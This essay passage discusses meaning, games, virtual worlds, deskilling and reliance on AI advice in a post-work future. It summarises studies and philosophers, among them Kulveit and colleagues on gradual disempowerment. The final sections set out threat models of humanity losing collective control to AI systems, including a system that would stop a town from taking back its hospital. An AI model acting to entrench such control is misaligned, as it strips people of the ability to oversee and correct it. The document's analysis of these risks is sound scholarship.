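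Other philosophers doubt that achievement is the main point of games. Tasioulas argues that the primary good is play. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Defending Games*, thinks the value of struggling with obstacles may lie in achievement, beauty, education or fitness. *Games and the Good Life* defends both play and achievement. The dispute matters for utopia because most people are not very good at most games. A world of games would be much better for the talented if achievement is what counts, but if play counts too, someone who loses at tennis to an old friend every Saturday could still be doing something worthwhile.

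### Danaher's defence of withdrawal

*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) recommends that people leave the pursuit of knowledge and the relief of suffering to machines, which will do both better, and withdraw into a life of family, friends and game-like activities. Danaher begins with the hikikomori, the roughly half a million young people in Japan who have retreated into their homes, though he doesn't recommend their isolation.

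Danaher adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game must be trivial and its players must know it is. Winning doesn't make the world better or add to human knowledge. This condition rules out the historian Yuval Noah Harari's suggestion that religion and shopping are already virtual games in which people score points, since believers don't regard heaven as a trivial prize. What happens inside a game can still matter, because players can develop real skills and make real friends, and losing hurts.

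Danaher's most persuasive argument is that a game-like world would let people practice a craft for its own sake. A good cabinetmaker wants to make a table well, but if she has to live off her tables, she will probably have to make them faster and plainer than she would like. A game-like world would remove that pressure. Making furniture by hand is already close to a game by Suits's definition, because a factory could produce the table more efficiently. Danaher also borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that virtues make sense only within particular activities, so that a person is brave as a soldier or as a footballer rather than in general. If so, games could develop character as well as many serious pursuits do.

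Danaher also draws on Hannah Arendt, who distinguished between labour, which keeps people alive, work, which builds lasting things, and action, in which people do something new in one another's company. She ranked action highest and thought modern life was reducing everything to labour. Making a new move in front of fellow players resembles action, so Danaher thinks games could help restore it. He relies less on this argument because it will persuade only those who accept Arendt's ranking.

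Danaher also defends idleness as a form of autonomy. People who don't have to earn a living don't need to please employers or customers, so they can choose what to do for their own reasons. This is plausible for authenticity and freedom from pressure, but autonomy also requires options that matter, which is why Raz denied it to the man in the pit. If all of Marta's choices were about which game to play next, she would lack autonomy for the same reason, however comfortable she was. In Danaher's world she avoids this mainly because she can still make serious decisions outside games, about her family and friends.

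The obvious criticism is that such a life would be poorer than one spent discovering things and helping others. Danaher replies that human goods are too varied to rank neatly, since people who devote themselves to a great cause often neglect their children. He adds that people may have a duty to withdraw anyway. If self-driving cars are safer, nobody should put others at risk by insisting on driving, and no doctor should get in the way of a better machine. This seems right about Helena, but it shows only that she should stop diagnosing patients, and her next pursuit could still be worth less to her than her old one was.

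He replies to the charge of selfishness that withdrawal looks selfish only while people depend on each other's work. He concedes that players would still compete for fame and status, which might spoil games as money does now. But he points to the amateurs who play every week in leagues that nobody watches.

### Suits's doubts about his own utopia

Suits himself wasn't sure that people could bear to live as Danaher suggests. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, quotes a passage in which the utopians come to think their lives are hardly worth living if they are merely games. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, then outlaw the computers' houses. In time, everyone forgets that carpentry and science were games and takes them for vital tasks. In an unpublished story, Suits imagined this happening over and over. Bored people in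 a paradise invent rules to give themselves something to strive for. Their descendants forget where the rules came from, work hard to free themselves from striving, and become bored again when they succeed.

Danaher's condition that players know their games are trivial is therefore also the weak point of his proposal. If Suits's utopians are typical, people can either feel that their purposes are important or know that they made those purposes up, but they can't easily do both for a whole lifetime. Research Outreach (2020) describes this as a choice between delusion and oblivion. It reports that the philosopher Deborah Vossen looks for a way out in the experience of being "in the zone", when someone is so absorbed that nothing else matters. A chess player in a difficult endgame doesn't worry about whether chess is trivial, but she might well worry about it afterwards, especially if she has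 nothing else to do the next day.

Suits's story is fiction, and chess players offer some evidence against it. They know that chess is a game, and few have tried to convince themselves otherwise. But very few have had to rely on chess as their only source of purpose.

### Knell and Rüther's alternative

The philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther agree with Danaher that automation threatens achievement, but they don't think games can make up for the loss. They accept that people could flourish in a world of games, because people could be happy there, develop skills and show courage, but they deny that this would make those people's lives meaningful. They share Danaher's view that meaning requires a person to bring about something objectively valuable, and they argue that games don't meet this condition. They add that counting sincere efforts as well as results doesn't help, because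 a player who knows that her game is trivial can't sincerely be trying to do something of great value by winning it.

Knell and Rüther's main example is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill forever. Suppose the gods relent and let the stone stay at the top after it has rolled down a million times. Sisyphus now has a goal he can reach and a very large artificial obstacle. Knell and Rüther think this fits Danaher's definition of a game exactly, but they doubt that it makes his activity meaningful.

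The example of Sisyphus is a weaker objection than it looks. Sisyphus didn't choose his obstacle, so by Suits's definition he isn't playing a game. His task is also extremely repetitive, and Hurka denies that repetitive achievements have much value. If Sisyphus had volunteered, and each ascent needed a new route and a new technique, he would be something like a mountaineer. His life would then no longer be obviously meaningless, though some people would still call it that.

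Knell and Rüther's own proposal is that governments expand work such as nursing, teaching, childcare and therapy, and share it out so that everyone could have a small part-time job helping other people. They also want people to spend more of their free time understanding science and art, which they think most people would find more meaningful than playing a trivial game. Following a difficult theory or a symphony takes real effort, and Hauskeller makes a similar point about reading a wonderful book, though philosophers have often dismissed such pursuits as too passive.

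The part about jobs would work well under shallow redundancy, when human help was still useful. It depends on the assumption that machines can't replace people in caring for others because they have no consciousness or empathy. Knell and Rüther acknowledge that this assumption needs more defence. A superintelligence might comfort patients better than a nurse even if it felt nothing, and some patients would prefer it. Under deep redundancy, only the part about understanding is fairly secure. Knell and Rüther also admit that people with little interest in caring or culture would find less meaning than others. They might reasonably prefer Danaher's world, and a society could offer both.

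### Virtual worlds and the experience machine

Danaher's games don't require computers, but many of the most elaborate ones would probably take place in virtual worlds. *The ontology of virtual worlds* (Carrigan, 2022) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers defines a virtual world as an interactive, computer-generated world, and virtual reality as one that is also immersive. The standard reason for distrusting a life spent in a virtual world is a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974.

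Nozick imagined an experience machine that stimulates a person's brain to give her any experiences she likes. She could believe she was curing cancer or climbing Everest while connected to the machine. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. Hurka argues that life on the machine lacks a connection to reality. People on it have false beliefs about where they are, and they never reach any of their goals, even if they are sure they have.

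People might also refuse because they prefer the life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested for this by reversing the question, asking people to suppose that they had been living in such a machine by mistake and could either stay or return to their real life. Many wanted to stay, and most did when he told them that they were in prison outside the machine. If people cared above all about reality, nearly everyone should have wanted to leave. Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias by having people choose for a stranger who had already spent time both in and out of the machine. Their answers were much more divided than answers to Nozick's original question usually are.

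These experiments weaken Nozick's argument by suggesting that people refuse to plug in partly because they dislike change. They don't show that reality is unimportant. Status quo bias could equally explain why people in De Brigard's version wanted to stay, and someone who prefers the machine to prison may still value reality, only less than staying out of prison. The bias would also affect any future vote on the matter. People who had grown up in virtual worlds would probably judge them more favorably than Marta does, and neither they nor Marta would be neutral.

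Many virtual worlds lack the features that make Nozick's machine disturbing. Suppose Marta and her friend Ines meet every evening to build a virtual city together. Marta knows the city is virtual. Nobody has scripted what happens there, so it depends on what the two of them decide, and their quarrels about the harbour are real. Chalmers argues that virtual worlds with real choices and other people in them can escape Nozick's objection. He holds that "virtual reality is genuine reality", made of digital objects instead of physical ones, and according to Carrigan, he concludes that people could lead fully meaningful lives there. Carrigan is sceptical but thinks the idea is hard to dismiss.

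Philosophers disagree about whether virtual things are real. In *The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds*, Fraser (2024) compares Chalmers's view with that of Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman, who treat virtual worlds as a kind of fiction, and finds both unsatisfactory. Much of what matters to Marta doesn't depend on who is right. Even if the harbour is fictional, Ines isn't, and neither is the skill Marta gains by designing it. A chess game on a screen is as much a chess game as one on a wooden board. But if Ines were a program and Marta had been deceived into believing she was a woman in Lisbon, Marta would be partly back in the experience machine, with a false belief about what she cared about most.

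*Unconditional Basic Meaning as Digital Public Good* proposes that, as machines take over jobs and chores, governments give everyone access to AI-powered virtual worlds that foster creativity, personal growth and fulfilment. The proposal responds to i-risk, the danger that people lose their ikigai. Its name recalls unconditional basic income, but meaning is harder to provide than money. On a subjectivist theory, the plan succeeds if people come to care about what they do in these worlds. On Knell and Rüther's theory, it mostly fails unless people do something of value there, such as teaching one another.

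The proposal would at least prevent such worlds from becoming a luxury. It would be more promising if the worlds were shared, since the presence of other people is a large part of what distinguishes them from Nozick's machine. But Ziesche and Yampolskiy hope for worlds tailored to each individual, and the more closely a world fits Marta, the less reason Ines has to spend her evenings there.

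## How reliance on better advice weakens judgement and skill

In Danaher's world of games, people keep their autonomy mainly because they still make serious decisions about their families and friends. But a superintelligent system could advise them on those decisions too, and its advice would usually be better than their own judgement. Nobody would have to follow it, but sensible people mostly would, and over the years they might lose the ability to make these decisions without it.

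### Why each decision to defer looks right

In a hypothetical case, Marta makes about a hundred moderately important decisions a year, such as whether to see a doctor about a mole or what to say to a friend whose marriage is failing. On her own she gets 70 of them right, and the system would get 95 right. For each decision, the system's answer is more likely to be right than hers, so she always takes it and makes 25 fewer mistakes a year.

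Suppose that judgement weakens when people don't use it, and that after five years of following the system, Marta would get only 60 decisions right on her own. Following it would then save her 35 mistakes a year, which is a stronger reason to defer than she had at the start, but only because deferring has weakened her judgement.

She could keep in practice by making 20 of the hundred decisions herself. She would make about five extra mistakes (20 × 0.25) if she did this in the first year, and about seven (20 × 0.35) if she waited five years to start. Each mistake would harm something specific, perhaps her child's health, while practising on one more decision would hardly improve her judgement. She could therefore stop practising, much as people stop exercising because no single run makes them fit.

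Marta could instead practise without making extra mistakes by deciding first, then asking the system, and changing her decision if it disagreed. This would take more time, and it works only if she really decides before she looks, which is hard when the answer is so easy to get. Helena, the diagnostician with forty patients waiting, had no time for it.

Marta has lost nothing if the system is always available and only correct decisions matter. But the system might fail one day, and she would then make ten more mistakes a year than she used to. She might also need her own judgement to notice when the system is wrong. Or deciding for herself might be worth something even when she makes worse decisions.

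### Raz on when to defer

Joseph Raz, who imagined the man in the pit, also asked what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) revised and defended his answer, which he called the service conception of authority. On this view, an authority is legitimate when it meets two conditions.

Under the "normal justification thesis", an authority is justified only if a person would act better on the reasons that already apply to her if she tries to follow the authority than if she doesn't. A patient's reason to finish her antibiotics is the bacteria, not the doctor's rank, but she will probably deal with the bacteria better if she follows the doctor's instructions. Under the "independence condition", the matter must also be one where it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself.

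Raz also thought that an authority's directive should replace a person's own judgement, not just add to it. Helena's case shows why, since her patients would have done better overall if she had simply accepted the machine's diagnoses. Someone with a good reason to accept an authority should therefore usually stop second-guessing it, but this also gives her little practice in making her own judgements.

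The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets this claim against Raz's theory. A follower of Raz can say that a woman who chooses a good doctor and does what he recommends is using her reason, not giving it up. Raz's theory mainly concerns authorities that give orders, such as governments, while the system in Marta's town only advises her. But if she treats its advice as settling the matter, she also has to ask whether she is using her reason or giving it up.

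A superintelligence would meet the first condition on nearly every subject. People would then have only the independence condition as a reason to decide anything for themselves, so its scope would determine which decisions they still had reason to make.

Marta plainly doesn't need to decide the dose of her father's medicine herself. It does matter that she decides for herself whom to marry, and not only because the decision shapes her life. Her husband wanted her to choose him, and he might be hurt to learn that she had accepted the system's highest-rated candidate, even if the rating was correct. Forgiving her brother is similar, since a person probably can't forgive someone just because a system recommends it. The choice of her daughter's school is less clear. Marta may care about making it herself, but her daughter would have to live with a bad one. Deciding for oneself should probably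 count for less when someone else would suffer from the mistakes.

Deferring on small decisions causes a different problem. Perhaps none of the hundred decisions Marta makes each year is one where deciding for herself matters more than deciding correctly, and the one about her mole certainly isn't. But if she defers on all of them, she may be unable to judge well whether to leave her husband, which does seem to be hers to decide. She should therefore apply Raz's condition to whole ranges of decisions rather than to each one separately. It may then be reasonable for her to make some minor decisions herself, even badly, so that she is able to make major ones.

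### Mill and Kant on using one's own judgement

John Stuart Mill believed that judgement depends on practice, writing in *On Liberty* (1859): "The mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used." He thought that someone who lets other people choose his plan of life needs no ability except imitation. Mill granted that such a person might stay on a good path and out of harm's way, but asked what that person's worth as a human being would be. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, try law cases and say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to replace people with them.

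Studies can support or undermine Mill's claim that abilities develop only through use. His claim about human worth is a value judgement, and someone who cares only about how well people's lives go could reject it. Mill thought adults should learn from other people's experience, including their advice, but interpret it for themselves.

In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant said that people who can't use their own understanding without someone else's guidance are in a state of "minority", like children. He blamed them for it when they lacked courage rather than understanding. He wrote that it is so convenient to have a book that understands for you, a pastor who has a conscience for you and a doctor who decides on your diet.

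An AI adviser could do all three jobs, but Kant's accusation doesn't fit Marta very well. She defers to the system because she has seen that its record is better than hers, not because she is timid. Few people today would blame her for following a doctor's dietary advice either. Kant's example of the pastor is more convincing. If Marta apologises to her brother because the system tells her she owes him an apology, but she doesn't understand what she is apologising for, she has done the right thing, though her brother would probably notice that she doesn't understand.

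### Enfeeblement, moral deskilling and the hearth

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a society-wide version of this loss "enfeeblement." *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) summarises his fear that as AI systems take over more work, people will gradually lose the knowledge needed to maintain their own civilisation, until they are "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines." People spend years learning to run hospitals and power stations largely because somebody has to. If nobody has to, young people can reasonably ask why they should learn, and those who might have taught them will eventually die. An enfeebled society would also have lost collective control over its future. Russell thinks the remedy has to be cultural as well as technical, and recommends an ethos of "autonomy, agency, and ability."

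Social scientists had long used "deskilling" for what happened to craftsmen when machines took over the difficult parts of their trades. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher now at the University of Edinburgh, applied the idea to moral skills. Like Aristotle, she thinks people learn these skills, such as knowing when to be frank with a friend, by practising in many different situations. If machines deal with those situations, people may lose the skills or never acquire them. She worried about robots that care for the elderly, for example, because people learn to be patient and kind partly by looking after others. But she thought technology could also help people develop moral skills.

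Moral deskilling is also harder to notice than most losses of skill. Someone who has forgotten how to do long division finds out the next time he tries, but a man who no longer notices when his wife is upset has lost the ability he would need to see that something is wrong.

In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), Albert Borgmann compared a hearth with a central heating system. A hearth warmed the house, gave the family a place to gather, and gave each member a job, such as cutting wood or laying the fire. Central heating supplies only the warmth, and the family needs no skill to enjoy it. Borgmann called this pattern the device paradigm. A device makes one good available easily and at any time, while its machinery stays out of sight.

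Before the AI system existed, Marta would have asked her father and two or three friends which school to choose. The system gives her better advice than they would have, but by asking them she would also have learned what each of them thought children needed, and they would have known that she valued their opinion.

Borgmann's comparison shows that someone who counts only the warmth will miss part of what changed when radiators replaced hearths. It doesn't show that people should have kept their hearths, which filled rooms with smoke and which someone had to get up in the cold to light. Families with radiators can still eat together, and they can light a fire on Sundays, though a fire that nobody needs for warmth is close to a game.

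### Rousse on the capacity to care

B. Scot Rousse, a philosopher at Berkeley and the Topos Institute, belongs to the same tradition as Borgmann. He thinks Russell has misidentified what is most at risk, and that people could lose the capacity to care as well as their knowledge and autonomy.

By caring, Rousse means that some things matter to a person and others don't, so that she has reasons to get involved in the world. Caring in this sense isn't the same as affection, and it is morally neutral, since a drug cartel cares about its business as much as Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its patients. Rousse draws on Brian Christian's work on caregiving but focuses on the ability of the person being helped to care about anything. He divides this ability into four skills and suggests a question about AI systems for each.

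| Skill | What it involves | What Rousse would ask about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Receptivity | Being struck by something as important before calculating its usefulness | Does it expand or narrow people's openness to what matters? |
| Linguistic articulation | Turning a vague sense that something is off into words that other people can act on | Does it support people's own work of finding the words, or replace it? |
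| Commitment under uncertainty | Staking oneself on a person or project without guarantees | Does it clarify the commitment, or absorb it into a recommendation? |
| Conscientious coordination | Making requests and promises, and putting things right when they go wrong | Does it strengthen these practices or bypass them? |

For example, a dating app with ready-made options leaves less room for falling for someone unexpected. If AI agents handle all the scheduling in an office, colleagues make fewer promises to each other and get less practice at keeping them. Rousse thinks all four skills need constant practice, because a person who cares about something is never finished with it. A system that always supplies the best option removes chances for practice, and he wants designers to build systems that preserve them.

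Rousse's example of articulation is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise and organise against something they had suffered at work. Most of these women took the phrase from someone else, and it still made their own experience clearer to them. A phrase suggested by an AI might do the same. Rousse partly allows for this, since he wants AI to help people put their concerns into provisional words. The danger he describes arises when people send the machine's words without checking whether they mean them.

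Rousse offers no evidence that people who use AI care less about anything, and people can care about something without being skilled at it. Marta's father would forget every birthday in the family without his phone, but nobody thinks he loves his grandchildren any less. Rousse's point about commitment is more persuasive. Marta and her husband married without knowing how it would turn out, and part of what they offered each other was their willingness to take that risk. A couple whom the system had matched with a 97 per cent chance of success would offer each other less of that willingness, because they would be risking less.

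### What happened to doctors who used AI

There is still very little evidence on whether using AI makes experts lose skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, which was about colonoscopies.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen, and they used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4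 per cent of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, when they worked without it. The estimated fall of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

With the tool switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. After adjustment for differences between patients, that gap could have been due to chance.

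The fall may have had causes other than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues didn't randomly assign anyone to a period with or without AI. Poland also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see other patients, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The doctors may have been busier, or their patients may have differed in ways the records didn't show.

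A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting harm. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The study measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

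| Phase | Less experienced doctors (7) | Experienced doctors (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After AI was removed | 36.3% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the tool than before getting it. But three of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than thirty examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

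Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to when the researchers measured performance. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A decline might therefore occur while people have the tool and disappear after they lose it. This fits the Polish team's explanation that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. If that is right, the Polish doctors lost concentration rather than skill. Concentration is easier to recover, but the patients they saw in the meantime would still have been examined less attentively.

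AI may also help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with a detection tool later did better on measures of quality than doctors who trained without one. They studied only six doctors, so this is weak evidence, but a tool that points out what a beginner has missed might teach her to see it.

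### What happened to people who learned with AI

Experiments on learning can assign people at random, so they give better evidence about causes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, and those who had it scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives it as 17 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. If such losses last, they would make people worse at noticing when an AI is wrong, and the ability to notice this is one of the main reasons to keep one's own judgement.

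The programmers used the assistant in very different ways. The four who delegated the whole task to it finished fastest and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven others, who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. These subgroups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the better learners may have preferred to ask about concepts. Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject, though the result was unfavourable to its products.

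*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions for about ten minutes, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The groups in the first experiment may have differed in ability from the start, so the second, which tested everyone beforehand, is more reliable. In the second experiment, people who had been given the assistant solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for the others. In the reading experiment, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent.

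People who had used AI also gave up more often. In the reading experiment, they skipped 8 per cent of the last questions, compared with 1 per cent in the other group. In the second fractions experiment, the figures were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that working something out begins to feel slow after a few instant answers, and that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do.

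These results are less alarming than they may sound. The people without AI had just solved eleven fraction problems by themselves, and many of those with AI had not, so much of the gap may come from missed practice rather than lost ability. Nobody's pay depended on correct answers, so a participant who was annoyed at losing the assistant had little reason to try. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

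Longer studies show less about causes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for a "signature" in their practice records as evidence of how they used AI. A stronger signature went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those with links to elite contests. Among recent entrants who reached the main university competition, those whose records had moved further towards the signature did better without AI. One explanation is that contests that ban AI select people who use it to practise more and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. If so, a society could preserve some skill by continuing to test people without AI, provided they still had a reason to take the tests.

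*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Experiments that measure learning have about a thousand participants at most, while records of everyday AI use cover millions of interactions but usually don't measure whether users learned anything.

Studies with more participants would not be enough to establish the general claim, because it is about judgement. A researcher can check answers about fractions and polyps, but not whether Marta should forgive her brother, so it is hard to say how to test her judgement. A doctor could become worse at spotting polyps and remain an excellent judge of people, but small declines in a hundred separate skills might also add up to a loss that no study of a single skill would detect. Present systems also make enough mistakes to give their users some reason to stay alert, and a system that was almost never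 wrong would give them much less.

### What people gained by giving up skills

People have worried about this kind of loss before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about an Egyptian king who objects to the invention of writing because people will rely on it and stop exercising their memories. The king was probably right about memory, since oral poets could perform works thousands of lines long and hardly anyone can now. But writing also let people follow arguments too long to keep in their heads and learn from authors they would never meet.

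Calculators had a similar effect. Few engineers today can work out a square root by hand. Marta never needed to when she still designed bridges, and she used the time she saved to compare more designs. Liu and colleagues reply that basic skills are prerequisites for more advanced ones, since a child who never masters fractions can't go on to algebra. So it matters when people get the tool. An engineer who learned to estimate first will notice she pressed the wrong key if her calculator gives a thickness of ten metres for a footbridge beam, but one who never learned to estimate might use that figure.

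Engineers who no longer had to do arithmetic could move on to design, but a superintelligence might leave engineers no more advanced work to move on to. The history of writing is therefore reassuring about present AI, but only partly so about a system that can do almost everything.

Advice can also give people more control over their lives. Suppose a woman has just moved to a new country and needs to sign a lease in a language she reads badly. Without help, she would sign whatever the landlord gave her. A good adviser tells her that one clause makes her pay for all repairs, and she decides that she can't accept it and asks for a change. The adviser hasn't replaced her judgement about leases, because she had none, and she can now act on what she cares about.

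Marta could get the same kind of help in choosing a school. The system could tell her that her daughter would probably learn more mathematics at one school and make closer friends at the other, and leave her to decide which matters more, rather than just name the best school. She would still practise the part of the decision that is most clearly hers, as long as the system didn't present the facts in a way that steered her. But she would have to want this kind of help. In the second fractions experiment, people with the assistant could have asked it for hints, but 61 per cent said they had mainly used it to get the answers.

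## Losing collective control, and whether a benevolent ruler would leave people free

Marta can ignore the system's advice about her daughter's school, but her town council would find it much harder to ignore the system's plan for the hospital, because it would need another plan and nobody in the town has done that kind of work for years. A society can therefore lose control of its future while its members still run their own lives quite well. Writers disagree about how likely this is, and about whether it would matter if the system governed well.

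In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose collective control without any AI system seizing power or wanting to. Companies, governments and individuals would replace people with machines that did the job better, usually for good reasons. Together, these decisions could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

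### Why institutions serve people

Economies and governments give people roughly what they want partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people's labour and thought matters more, though it is less visible.

The economy produces what ordinary people want largely because they do the work and spend the wages. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work too. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output.

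States also need people as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him, and they might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this dependence because no society has ever been without it.

People could lose collective control to machines through ordinary competition. A company whose managers review every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide in a second. Governments will automate their armies and offices because they fear that rival governments will. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but face few such costs when they use AI. Young people will stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which will leave employers with fewer people to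 hire.

### A state that lives on AI profits

A hypothetical country shows how a government's incentives could change. Its government collects 100 billion crowns a year, 90 billion from taxes on wages and 10 billion from taxes on AI companies' profits. Letting its schools decline would save 5 billion a year, but badly educated workers would eventually earn 9 per cent less, which would reduce tax revenue by 8.1 billion a year. The government therefore has a financial reason to maintain the schools, even if it doesn't care about children.

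Twenty years later, the government collects 300 billion crowns, 15 billion from wages and 285 billion from AI profits. Letting the schools decline would still save 5 billion but would now cost only 1.35 billion. A month-long general strike would now cost the government about 0.4 per cent of its annual revenue, down from 7.5 per cent. Meanwhile, a company that pays a third of the AI taxes could threaten to leave and take 95 billion with it, so the minister has far more reason to listen to the company than to the teachers.

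These figures describe only what a selfish government would do, and voters could still remove it. Kulveit and colleagues support their prediction with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to respond less to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. Pensioners are also some evidence against the prediction, since politicians court them even though they do little paid work.

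Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and police force, and that pensioners' votes count only because officials and soldiers respect the result of an election. If machines replaced the officials and soldiers too, a government could ignore an election with far fewer people's cooperation. The examples suggest that good institutions can survive when a state stops depending on people in one way, but nobody has seen what happens when it hardly depends on them at all.

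Governments could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. People would lose the influence they had over the government as taxpayers, and the government would gain influence over them as the source of their income. Refusing the money would leave people without wages even weaker, because they would also be destitute. It would be better to accept it and settle who controls the payments while the government still needs its citizens for other things.

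### Prosperity without influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich but lose their influence. If Marta's income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, she can buy twice as much as before, but her share of the economy falls to a fiftieth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped them make more elaborate art and share it more widely than ever, yet they have little power in the states where they live.

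Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get what they need in a world that looks wealthy. Companies run by AI might outbid them for land and energy. Entertainment could be almost free while food became unaffordable. The law could become so complicated that nobody could use it without AI, and a government that no longer needed people might treat them as a nuisance.

Marta's town has at most suffered relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues would still consider this an enormous loss if it happened to humanity as a whole, because people could no longer direct the world's resources towards their own ends. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also allow that humanity could survive and prosper yet be permanently disempowered. But they add that delegating decisions doesn't by itself disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, the option of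 replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

By that standard, Marta's town has merely delegated the running of its hospital if the council could vote tomorrow to take over and then run it, even badly. But if nobody knows how to run a hospital, or the system would prevent them from trying, the town has lost control of it, even if the council still meets every month.

### Whether people would resist

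Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people appear in such scenarios mostly as onlookers. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, roughly the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In their account, all feedback makes the problem worse, but people often resist technology that threatens them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI.

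People who expect AI to ruin them might organise before it does, just as a bank can fail because enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the approach of very advanced AI, even before it arrives. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, facing a resistance movement of people who have lost their jobs or autonomy. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions.

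This is a good reply to anyone who thinks gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that. They recommend taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and measuring how much influence people have lost. But they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps.

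Jedlička's examples are also less reassuring than they seem. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of power. Employers don't have to negotiate with strikers whose work they don't need. Resistance would therefore have a much better chance if it came early, while hospitals still needed nurses and armies needed soldiers.

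Differences between countries could help people keep control or make it harder. A country that kept people in charge could show others that it was possible, but it might also fall behind rivals that didn't. Conflict could speed up the loss of control if a frightened government automated its police to deal with protests. Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say too little about conflict, but including it makes the future harder to predict without necessarily making it safer.

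### Sparrow's case against a friendly superintelligence

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people ruled by a superintelligent system would have lost their freedom even if it governed so well that nobody resisted. He starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Many people who worry about superintelligence have since tried to find ways to make it friendly. Sparrow thinks they have overlooked that a pet isn't free, however kind its owner is.

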